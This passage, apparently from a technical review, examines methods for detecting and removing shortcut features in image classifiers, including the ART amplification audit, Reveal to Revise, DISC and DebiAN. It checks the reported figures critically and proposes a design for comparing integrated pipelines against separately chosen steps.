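The seven correction methods barely changed how accurately linear probes could predict the shortcut features. Within each class on Waterbirds, probes predicted the background with 85.0% accuracy after standard training and 84.6% on average after correction. The corresponding accuracies were 77.6% and 77.4% for gender on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% for the setting on SpuCoDogs.

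ART found much larger differences. The table shows worst-group accuracy before and after amplification, in per cent, followed by the change in shortcut errors in percentage points. Shortcut errors are the share of conflicting examples where the model gives the label the shortcut predicts.

| Model | Waterbirds: accuracy | Waterbirds: shortcut errors | SpuCoDogs: accuracy | SpuCoDogs: shortcut errors |
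|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 11.8 → 4.5 | +35.9 | 33.4 → 2.0 | +32.0 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3 → 47.3 | −7.0 | 77.4 → 75.2 | −10.0 |
| Group DRO | 64.0 → 55.3 | +17.6 | 85.6 → 74.8 | −4.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 81.3 → 72.1 | +38.2 | 86.0 → 74.6 | +15.6 |
| Just Train Twice | 30.3 → 23.2 | +18.0 | 83.0 → 71.6 | +11.3 |
| Adapted NegGrad+ | 38.9 → 10.7 | +37.0 | 70.6 → 34.4 | +34.4 |
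| Adapted SCRUB | 28.3 → 8.4 | +38.4 | 55.8 → 10.0 | +44.4 |
| Adapted SalUn | 20.6 → 7.8 | +39.4 | 68.0 → 23.6 | +40.3 |
| Adapted SSD | 36.8 → 16.7 | +42.6 | 64.6 → 43.6 | +20.5 |

On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy fell by 2.2 points for balanced retraining and by 21.0 to 45.8 points for the adapted unlearning methods. On CelebA, it fell by 2.7 points for balanced retraining and by at least 22.8 points for every other model. Lu and Ji conclude that the adapted methods often leave a shortcut that can be restored, and that Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting are closer to functional decoupling in several settings.

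### How well the results support that conclusion

A small drop in accuracy can wrongly suggest that a shortcut is hard to restore, because a model with low accuracy cannot fall far. Lu and Ji count a drop of more than 15 points as substantial, as a rough guide. On Waterbirds, the model with standard training relies on the background most openly, but its accuracy started at 11.8% and fell by only 7.3 points. Adapted SalUn also stayed under the cut-off, with a drop of 12.8 points. Both models lost 62% of their initial accuracy, compared with 6% for balanced retraining, and their shortcut errors rose by more than 35 points.

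The figures for Deep Feature Reweighting on Waterbirds contradict each other. They show a small drop in accuracy and 38.2 points more shortcut errors, which would make it an even clearer case if both were right. With two possible labels, every error on a conflicting example is a shortcut error. A worst-group accuracy of 72.1% after amplification therefore limits the shortcut error rate to 27.9%, but a rise of 38.2 points from the starting rate of 17.2% would bring it to 55.4%. If the accuracy is right, shortcut errors rose by at most 10.7 points, whereas if the reported rise is right, Deep Feature Reweighting did about as badly as the adapted unlearning methods. Just Train Twice on SpuCoDogs has the same problem even before amplification, with a worst-group accuracy of 83.0% and shortcut errors of 31.7%.

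The starting accuracies on Waterbirds are also unusually low. Other researchers got worst-group accuracies of roughly 58% to 75% with standard training of a ResNet-50. Jain and colleagues reached 85.5% by subsampling the groups, compared with 50.3% for balanced retraining here. The adapted methods may therefore have started from a network that relied on the background more than usual.

Lu and Ji's control directions rule out some alternative explanations. On every dataset, average worst-group accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points when they shuffled the attribute labels before computing the direction, and by at most 0.2 points when they used random directions. But random directions are a weak control, because in a representation with 2,048 numbers, a random direction hardly overlaps with the head's weights, so moving along it should change little.

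Amplifying the direction that separates the two labels is a stricter control. This lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, 24.0 on CelebA and 28.0 on SpuCoDogs, compared with 16.5, 32.2 and 28.3 for ART, so a drop in accuracy is not specific to the shortcut. The change in shortcut errors is much more specific. On the same three datasets, it was 35.5, 17.6 and 25.2 points for ART, compared with 2.5, 1.5 and −1.0 for the label direction.

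The size of the effect also depends on the settings. On CelebA, the average drop grew from 4.2 to 32.2 points as β rose from 0.25 to 2, and Lu and Ji chose 2 because it made the differences between models easy to measure. Removing all, rather than half, of the overlap with the label direction in step 1 reduced the drop to 1.9 points. Lu and Ji treat this overlap as a possible leak of label information, but it could also be part of the shortcut, since a shortcut changes a prediction by moving the representation towards the other label.

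Strong amplification may also produce representations unlike those of any real photograph. If 95% of the waterbirds used to compute the average were on water, the average in the worked example would be (1, 0.9) instead of (1, 0). Amplification would then move a waterbird on land from −1 to −4.8 on the background scale. A head that fails at −4.8 may still work well on every image it receives in use.

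ART's restriction to linear directions in the last representation matters more than its use of the true class to choose the direction. Choosing the direction with the model's predicted class still produced average drops of 13.2 points on Waterbirds, 25.5 on CelebA and 18.5 on SpuCoDogs. But because of the linear restriction, a model could pass ART while still encoding the shortcut in a form that no single direction captures.

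Lu and Ji give no probe score for balanced retraining, a comparison that the class-unlearning studies show to be necessary. The background may be just as readable in the retrained model. The average over the seven methods also includes Deep Feature Reweighting, which refits only the head. Freezing the layers that produce the representation necessarily preserves it, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) points out in another experiment.

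Training for the four adapted methods was meant to make the attribute harder to predict within each class, but the unchanged probe scores suggest that it largely failed. The large drops in the ART results may therefore reflect these particular adaptations more than unlearning in general. All of this evidence comes from one preprint.

Lu and Ji also used ART to repair the model produced by adapted NegGrad+, refitting its head on both ordinary and amplified representations. On SpuCoDogs, worst-group accuracy rose from 70.6% to 79.2% on ordinary images and from 34.4% to 74.8% after amplification. On CelebA, it rose from 46.1% to 71.1% after amplification but fell from 81.8% to 50.6% on ordinary images. A model can therefore do well on ART and still be worse at its task, especially if ART was used to train it.

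### Is a readable but unused attribute a defect?

There is little reason to call a suppressed shortcut a defect if nobody will change the classifier, since an attribute that the head ignores causes no wrong predictions. Le and colleagues' refitted networks, for example, did much better although their neuron scores hardly changed. Erasing the attribute could also damage core features. A hospital may even want a patient's sex to remain readable so that it can check whether the model's errors depend on sex.

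The case is stronger when someone will train the model further. Dolgova and colleagues proved that even one update to the head can make hidden differences in the representation affect the predictions. For example, if a clinic refits a skin-lesion model on its own photographs, and rulers again appear mostly beside melanomas, the new head could relearn the shortcut. Privacy is a separate concern, because organisations that exchange representations, as in the systems Yu and colleagues studied, also share any information that others can extract from them.

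However, a new head could also learn the same shortcut from a balanced retrained model, or from an ordinary pretrained network that encodes rulers. Being able to read the shortcut from a corrected model's representation therefore does not show that the removal method did worse than retraining. A more informative test would be to train one new head on the corrected model's representation and another on a balanced retrained model's, using the same biased data, and compare their shortcut errors. More errors from the corrected model's head would show that the removal had left more risk than retraining would. Yong and colleagues make this kind of comparison for forgotten classes in their relearning experiment, but Lu and Ji's audit does not include it for shortcuts.

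## One pipeline compared with separate steps

Most removal methods need some information about the shortcut, such as group labels, masks, a concept direction or a list of suspect images. In many experiments, researchers supply this information because they already know what the shortcut is. A pipeline instead gets it from a detector, uses it to correct the model, and usually tests the model again.

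### What joining the steps could add

A single pipeline is attractive mainly because it can reduce labelling. Group DRO needs a group label for each of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, while a detector might need a person to check only a few dozen. But separate methods can provide the same benefit, because a detector from one paper can supply labels to a removal method from another.

A pipeline can also repeat the search after each correction. If a model relies mostly on coloured patches, its weaker reliance on rulers may be hard to notice until the reliance on patches is corrected.

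Sharing a representation between steps can save computation. For example, the same concept direction can rank images for annotators, locate a band-aid in each image, and serve as the direction that RR-ClArC penalises.

### How detection errors carry over

Errors in detection become errors in removal. Waterbirds has 1,057 training images of waterbirds on water and 56 of waterbirds on land. Suppose a detector flags 78 of these images as conflicting and is right about 39. The removal method then gives the flagged images half of the total weight. The share of weight on land backgrounds is

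½ × 39/78 + ½ × 17/1,035 = 0.26,

where 17 is the number of land images that the detector missed, out of 1,035 unflagged images. Perfect detection would give 50%. If the landbirds were perfectly balanced and both classes had equal weight, a bird on land would still be a landbird about two times in three.

Other detectors give these results:

| Detector | Images flagged | Correctly flagged | Weight on land backgrounds |
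|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| The example above | 78 | 39 | 26% |
| Finds every land image, with many false alarms | 112 | 56 | 25% |
| Finds half of them, with no false alarms | 28 | 28 | 51% |
| Perfect | 56 | 56 | 50% |

For this removal method, false alarms do more harm than missed images. Missing images causes a different problem, because the network could memorise the 28 images in the fourth row, each of which has 1.8% of the total weight.

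The same errors can affect another removal method differently. Suppose researchers use the flagged images to compute a pattern-based concept direction. If the 39 false alarms were a random sample of waterbirds on water, they would shorten the difference between the two averages but hardly change its direction. If the false alarms were mostly blurred photographs, the direction would include blur as well as background, and removing that direction could damage the model. The best detector may therefore depend on the removal method.

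Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses errors in a pipeline that edits images, for instance by replacing the background. An automatic check accepts an edit if the bird still looks the same. Sometimes it wrongly accepts an edit that has changed the bird, and the image keeps its old label. In a simple linear model, suppose the core feature matches the label in 95% of images. If a fraction δ of the accepted edits reverse the core feature, it matches the label in only

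0.95 × (1 − δ) + 0.05 × δ

of the training images. If the edits cover every shortcut, the classifier still learns the right rule as long as δ is below 50%. But if they miss one shortcut that matches the label in 90% of images, the core feature has to stay above 90%, and the limit on δ falls to 5.6%. An incomplete detector therefore leaves much less room for bad edits.

Noise-free data can make the problem worse. In one of Alavi's simulations, a single bad edit among 1,000 training points reduced worst-group accuracy to zero once the classifier had fitted that point, after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance to bad edits. Alavi recommends having people check a random sample of accepted edits and discarding any type that fails too often.

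### Reveal to Revise

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues combine several of the methods described earlier into a cycle:

1. Search for suspicious behaviour with SpRAy, which groups unusual explanations, or CRP, which shows what single units contribute. A person decides which findings are artefacts.
2. Collect the images with the artefact, fit a concept direction to them, and use it to mark the artefact's location.
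3. Correct the model with RRR, CDEP or one of the two versions of ClArC.
4. Test the model on clean images and on images with the artefact inserted, measure how much relevance still falls on the artefact, and return to step 1 if necessary.

They compared the corrections on skin-lesion images with two artefacts, natural band-aids and a text planted in 10% of the melanoma training images. Each correction fine-tuned only the last layers, for ten passes through the data. F1 scores on images with the artefact inserted, in per cent, were:

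| Correction | ResNet-18, band-aids | ResNet-18, planted text | VGG16, band-aids | VGG16, planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 39.0 | 59.7 | 7.7 |
| RRR | 70.4 | 70.4 | 64.2 | 39.2 |
| CDEP | 71.5 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 7.2 |
| Projective ClArC | 69.2 | 38.9 | 61.8 | 7.6 |
| Augmentive ClArC | 70.1 | 52.9 | 62.4 | 12.5 |

RRR removed most of the planted text's effect on the ResNet-18 but lowered its score on clean images by three points. Only RRR helped the VGG16, and only partly. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the text's signal was too strong for the network to learn an alternative through fine-tuning of its last layers. The gains for band-aids were small.

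Every correction used the same findings from steps 1 and 2, so the comparison shows which correction works best with this detector, but not how much joining the steps helps. Measuring that would require running the same corrections with hand-drawn masks or with masks from a different detector. Pahde and colleagues also do not report how many hours of human work the automatic masks saved.

Their 2025 extension, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, added semi-automatic annotation and tested the framework on four medical datasets, covering skin lesions, images of the gut, chest X-rays and recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In the heart recordings, the researchers planted noise in the first second of one channel for patients with an enlarged left ventricle. They found the noise both by clustering explanations and examining internal units, so the detection methods are not limited to images.

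One correction, reactive projective ClArC, uses detection while the model is running. Unlike the ordinary version, it removes the artefact's direction only when an image meets a condition, such as the concept direction indicating that the artefact is present. For a ResNet-50 and three planted artefacts, Pahde and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent:

| Artefact | Ordinary version, clean images | Reactive version, clean images | Reactive version, images with the artefact |
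|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle around skin lesions | 82 | 87 | 60 |
| Timestamp on gut images | 83 | 97 | 92 |
| Brighter chest X-rays | 72 | 81 | 76 |

The first two columns isolate one benefit of joining the steps, since they use the same edit and differ only in the check for the artefact. The check prevented damage to clean images, but the black circle still lowered accuracy by 27 points.

The experiments provide less evidence about how annotation errors affect correction, because the researchers gave RRR the true location of each planted artefact instead of the masks from their own pipeline. This matters most for the black circle, which the automatic masks located poorly.

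### A pipeline for vision transformers

Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, remove the artefact from the image itself. A vision transformer still works if some of an image's tiles are missing, so the pipeline can delete those that contain a shortcut:

1. Divide the images into two clusters by their representations.
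2. Take the 20 images closest to the centre of each cluster, and find the tiles that differ most from those in the other cluster.
3. Have a language model that accepts images describe these tiles, and a second language model summarise the descriptions. A person, or a formula, chooses the cluster that contains the shortcut.
4. In every new image, delete the tiles that resemble the chosen cluster's typical tiles.
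5. Retrain the last layer on images with those tiles deleted.

They tested it on skin lesions with coloured patches, knee X-rays with a planted hospital tag, and ImageNet photographs of cartons, which often have a watermark in Chinese characters. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent, followed by how often the pipeline deleted at least one tile:

| | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Cartons |
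|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.7 | 37.3 | 69.0 |
| Subsampling groups | 52.7 | 47.7 | 80.3 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 59.3 | 41.7 | 80.3 |
| Just Train Twice | 66.3 | 40.0 | 72.0 |
| Pipeline without step 5 | 61.0 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Full pipeline | 74.7 | 81.7 | 87.0 |
| Images with the shortcut that lost a tile | 89.6 | 100.0 | 86.0 |
| Images without the shortcut that lost a tile | 5.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 |

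On the knee X-rays, detection was perfect by this measure, and deleting the tiles produced almost all of the gain. On the other two datasets, the pipeline missed some shortcuts, and retraining added 12 to 14 points. Perhaps retraining compensates for incomplete detection, but three datasets are too few to show this.

The ablation without step 5 measures the effect of retraining, but not the effect of linking detection to removal. To measure that link, one could delete the same number of tiles at random, delete the tiles that truly contain the artefact, or give the detected groups to Deep Feature Reweighting. Kuhn and colleagues mention that several alternative components worked about as well as the ones they chose, but give no figures. If they are right, the particular combination may matter less than having some detector and some way of deleting tiles.

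The comparison with other methods is impressive in that the pipeline, unlike the competing methods, needs no group labels. However, the datasets were unusually hard for methods that balance groups. Only 10 of the 2,000 malignant training images had a patch, so subsampling every group to 10 images would leave 40 in total. That probably explains why subsampling lowered average accuracy across the groups from 86.2% to 74.3%.

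On skin lesions, the pipeline took 121 seconds, which was slower than Deep Feature Reweighting (27 seconds) but much faster than Just Train Twice (2,886 seconds). Kuhn and colleagues ran the pipeline on a laptop. Its detection and removal steps use the same internal vectors for the tiles, so it does not need a separate model to locate the artefact.

The choice in step 3 is risky if no person is involved. The formula favours a cluster in which most images belong to one class and the model's predictions are confident, correct for that class and wrong for others. It always picks one of the two clusters, even if the model uses no shortcut. A core feature can also produce a cluster dominated by one class, so the pipeline might delete evidence that the model should use. A person can prevent this by reading the written summaries. In a study, 50 participants chose the correct description 91.2% of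 the time without seeing any images, compared with 51.3% by chance.

### Searching again during training

Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *Discover and Cure*, repeat detection throughout training. Their method, DISC, starts with 224 concepts such as "bed", "bamboo" and "stripes", and an image generator makes 200 pictures of each. DISC divides the training images of each class into clusters and combines clusters from different classes into subsets called environments. In each pass through the data, it then does the following:

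1. For each environment, calculate how training on it would change the classifier head, and how far that change would strengthen the link between a concept and a class.
2. Give the concept a score equal to the variance of these values across environments.
3. Blend pictures of high-scoring concepts into training images of the other classes, keeping the original labels.

If "bed" strengthens the prediction "cat" by 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, its score is 0.16. A cat's shape that contributes 0.5 in both environments has a score of zero. DISC would then blend beds into pictures of dogs, so that a bed no longer indicates a cat. The score relies on a spurious attribute's effect varying across the data, so DISC could miss a shortcut that is present in nearly every image of a class.

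One of the ablations comes close to comparing a pipeline with separate steps. It calculates the scores once, from a model after standard training, and uses them unchanged while training the new model. Another version skips detection and blends in concepts at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets and AUC for skin lesions, all in per cent:

| Version | Cats and dogs (MetaShift) | Waterbirds | Satellite images | Skin lesions |
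|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 64.5 | 85.9 | 32.1 | 49.3 |
| Detection once | 68.3 | 86.5 | 31.8 | 47.1 |
| Detection in every pass | 72.6 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 55.1 |

Repeating detection improved every result, by 2.2 to 8.0 points. On the satellite images and skin lesions, a single round of detection was no better than choosing concepts at random. Wu and colleagues found that using fixed scores on these two datasets weakened the shortcuts that scored highest at the start, but reliance on other shortcuts could grow.

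This is good evidence for repeating the search for shortcuts as a model changes. It is weaker evidence that DISC is better than a well-chosen pair of separate methods, because the ablation keeps DISC's own detector and removal method. Repeated detection also takes more computation. The Waterbirds result used group labels, because Wu and colleagues gave extra weight to the rare groups in training. The skin-lesion result is only about five points better than guessing, although the test set was built to reverse the correlations from training.

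DISC can tolerate some gaps in its list of concepts. With "bamboo" and "forest" deleted from the list, it selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. In the skin-lesion experiment, the list had no concept for rulers, but "stripes" seems to have substituted for it.

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, let a second network do the detection. Their method, DebiAN, alternates between training this discoverer and training the classifier. The discoverer divides the images of one class into two groups and minimises

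−log |average probability of the correct class in group 1 − the same average in group 2|.

If the classifier gives waterbirds on water an average probability of 0.9 and waterbirds on land 0.5, splitting the waterbird images by background gives a loss of 0.92. A random split makes the averages almost equal, so the loss is much higher. The classifier then gives more weight to images in the group where it does worse. As the classifier improves, the discoverer can find a different split.

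A second penalty favors groups of equal size, because the discoverer could otherwise put every image in one group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the data, where group sizes are usually unequal. Splitting the 1,113 waterbirds evenly, for example, would put at least 500 birds on water into the group meant for the 56 on land.

They tested DebiAN on handwritten digits with two coloured halves. In training, the left colour matched the digit in 99% of images and the right colour in 95%. Learning from Failure (LfF) is an earlier method that treats easily learned examples as aligned. EIIL, another earlier method, infers the groups once and then trains a new model. Accuracies in per cent were:

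| Left colour | Right colour | Standard training | LfF | EIIL | DebiAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Aligned | 100.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Aligned | Conflicting | 97.1 | 4.7 | 97.2 | 95.6 |
| Conflicting | Aligned | 27.5 | 98.6 | 70.8 | 76.5 |
| Conflicting | Conflicting | 5.2 | 5.1 | 10.9 | 16.0 |

LfF corrected for the left colour, but the model still depended on the right one. DebiAN did better with both, although its 16.0% in the last row is not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On hair colour in CelebA, DebiAN's worst-group accuracy was 52.9%, compared with 46.1% for EIIL and 37.9% for standard training.

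These results do not isolate the benefit of alternating. EIIL separates the steps but also uses a different rule for finding groups and a different training objective. The digit ablation removes the penalty for unequal groups, and this lowers DebiAN's average accuracy from 72.0% to 70.6%. A direct test would save the discoverer's groups from an early stage, then train a new classifier with DebiAN's weighting.

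### When removing one shortcut exposes another

The LfF result is an example of the Whac-a-Mole effect, which Zhiheng Li and colleagues described in 2023. According to Alavi, they found that mitigating one shortcut can increase reliance on another. In UrbanCars, one of their datasets, the background and an object beside the car are both shortcuts.

Alavi offers an explanation based on a linear model. Each feature has a strength. The core feature and any aligned shortcuts add to the score for the correct class, while conflicting shortcuts subtract from it. The model is right if the total is positive. In this invented example, the strengths are 1.0 for the car, 1.5 for the background and 0.8 for the object:

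| Shortcut removed | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 1.7 | −1.3 |
| Object | −0.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Background | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Removing the object makes the model fail when only the background conflicts, because the object had been helping it reach the right answer. The background's strength has not changed, so a group can get worse even if the model does not rely more on the remaining shortcut. The lowest total still rises from −1.3 to −0.5, and Alavi proves that worst-group accuracy never falls in this model as edits cover more shortcuts.

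The example also shows that order matters. Removing the background first makes every total positive, so the object no longer causes errors. Alavi proves that, in this linear setting, a detector that ranks edits by how much they change the model's score finds the strongest shortcut first. Real training can depart from the theory. In simulations that edited only half of the training examples, 35% of the predicted declines occurred.

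The three rounds in *Reveal to Revise* had a different outcome. Pahde and colleagues used RRR to correct a VGG16 for skin markers, then band-aids, then rulers, keeping the earlier penalties in place. In each cell, the first figure is the share of relevance on the artefact and the second is the F1 score on images with that artefact inserted, both in per cent:

| Corrected so far | Skin marker | Band-aid | Ruler | F1, original images |
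|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 / 61.3 | 45.5 / 59.7 | 24.2 / 60.5 | 73.9 |
| Skin marker | 13.1 / 61.6 | 35.0 / 61.0 | 21.3 / 60.7 | 73.8 |
| Skin marker, band-aid | 12.8 / 61.5 | 16.8 / 63.6 | 16.8 / 61.1 | 73.9 |
| All three | 14.6 / 62.0 | 15.7 / 63.4 | 8.5 / 64.0 | 74.0 |

Correcting the skin marker also reduced the relevance of band-aids and rulers, perhaps because the network represents all three with some of the same features. The researchers found no new shortcuts. The only sign of a reversal was a slight rise in the skin marker's relevance in the last round, from 12.8% to 14.6%, while its F1 score improved.

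These rounds do not refute the Whac-a-Mole effect. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layers, and they warn that new shortcuts might appear if they retrained more of the network. The artefacts may also rarely appear together, so removing one would seldom make the model more vulnerable to another. The corrections were also modest, since inserting any of the artefacts still lowered the F1 score by at least 10 points after the last round.

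The rounds also don't show that removing one shortcut helped to uncover the next, because the researchers had identified all three artefacts before the first correction. Correcting all three at once, with the same total amount of fine-tuning, would have tested whether working in rounds helped.

How shortcuts interact remains poorly understood. *MiMu* (2025), which tries to reduce transformers' reliance on several shortcuts at once, leaves the effect of their interactions to future work. On CelebA, Kuhn and colleagues' detector picked out clothing colour, jewellery and neckties instead of gender. They compare this to one shortcut replacing another, but ties and jewellery may have been visible signs of gender. A pipeline that deletes these signs could leave others, such as facial features, untouched.

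### A fair comparison

None of the studies discussed here compares a complete pipeline with separately chosen detection and removal methods while giving both the same amount of labelling and computation. DISC's ablation comes closest, but it varies only the timing of detection and does not keep computation equal. Kuhn and colleagues compare their pipeline with methods that receive more labels. In their work on text, Ravuru and Srivastava keep the removal method fixed and change the source of the groups, but they take their figure for hand-labelled groups from another paper.

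Alavi's experiments compare exact edits with automatic ones. Given a library of exact edits for each dataset, the pipeline used the model's mistakes to choose the right ones, and it beat methods with group labels on Waterbirds and UrbanCars. With edits from an image generator, it improved on standard training in five of six tests but did worse than with exact edits. The comparison shows how much imperfect edits reduce performance, but not whether another detector or removal method would have done better.

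Steinmann and colleagues note that researchers rarely compare removal methods with closely related ones, partly because the methods assume different information about the shortcut. A fair experiment would therefore start by putting the detectors' results into a common form. Each detector would give every training image a probability of containing the attribute. Researchers could convert these probabilities into weights for retraining, groups for Deep Feature Reweighting, or a concept direction for RR-ClArC. They would then test every detector with every removal method:

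| Source of labels | Group reweighting | Deep Feature Reweighting | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|
| True group labels | upper limit | upper limit | upper limit |
| Errors of a weak model | test | test | test |
| SpRAy with a concept direction | test | test | test |
| DebiAN's discoverer | test | test | test |
| Random labels | control | control | control |

Testing each removal method with true labels measures how well it could work without detection errors. The result is a practical upper limit rather than a strict one, since an inaccurate detector might occasionally help by chance. Testing with random labels measures how much of the gain comes from retraining itself. Each integrated pipeline would also run in its original form, with the same limits on human time and computation as the separate combinations. Those limits have to cover group labels used to choose settings and runs that researchers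 discard.

The results could then show whether components are good individually or work especially well together. Suppose detector A with removal method X reaches a worst-group accuracy of 80%, A with Y reaches 74%, B with X reaches 75%, and B with Y reaches 73%. If the two choices had independent effects, A with X should reach 74 + 75 − 73 = 76%. The extra four points would come from the match between A and X. A pipeline could also perform best simply because both its parts are good, in which case another researcher could use them separately with the same success.

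Detecting a four-point effect reliably takes many runs. If accuracy typically varies by 4 points between training runs, five runs of each combination give a standard error of about 3.6 points for this calculation. Sixteen runs of each reduce it to 2 points. Many of the comparisons above used only three runs, which is too few.

An experiment could test the value of repeated detection by comparing a pipeline that searches once and removes everything it finds with one that searches again after each correction. Both should get the same total computation, so the first could use what it saves on later searches for a more thorough initial search. The datasets should contain at least two shortcuts, with test images for every combination, because otherwise a pipeline could appear successful while moving its errors elsewhere. An additional dataset should have no known shortcut, to measure how much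 accuracy a pipeline loses when it removes something harmless.
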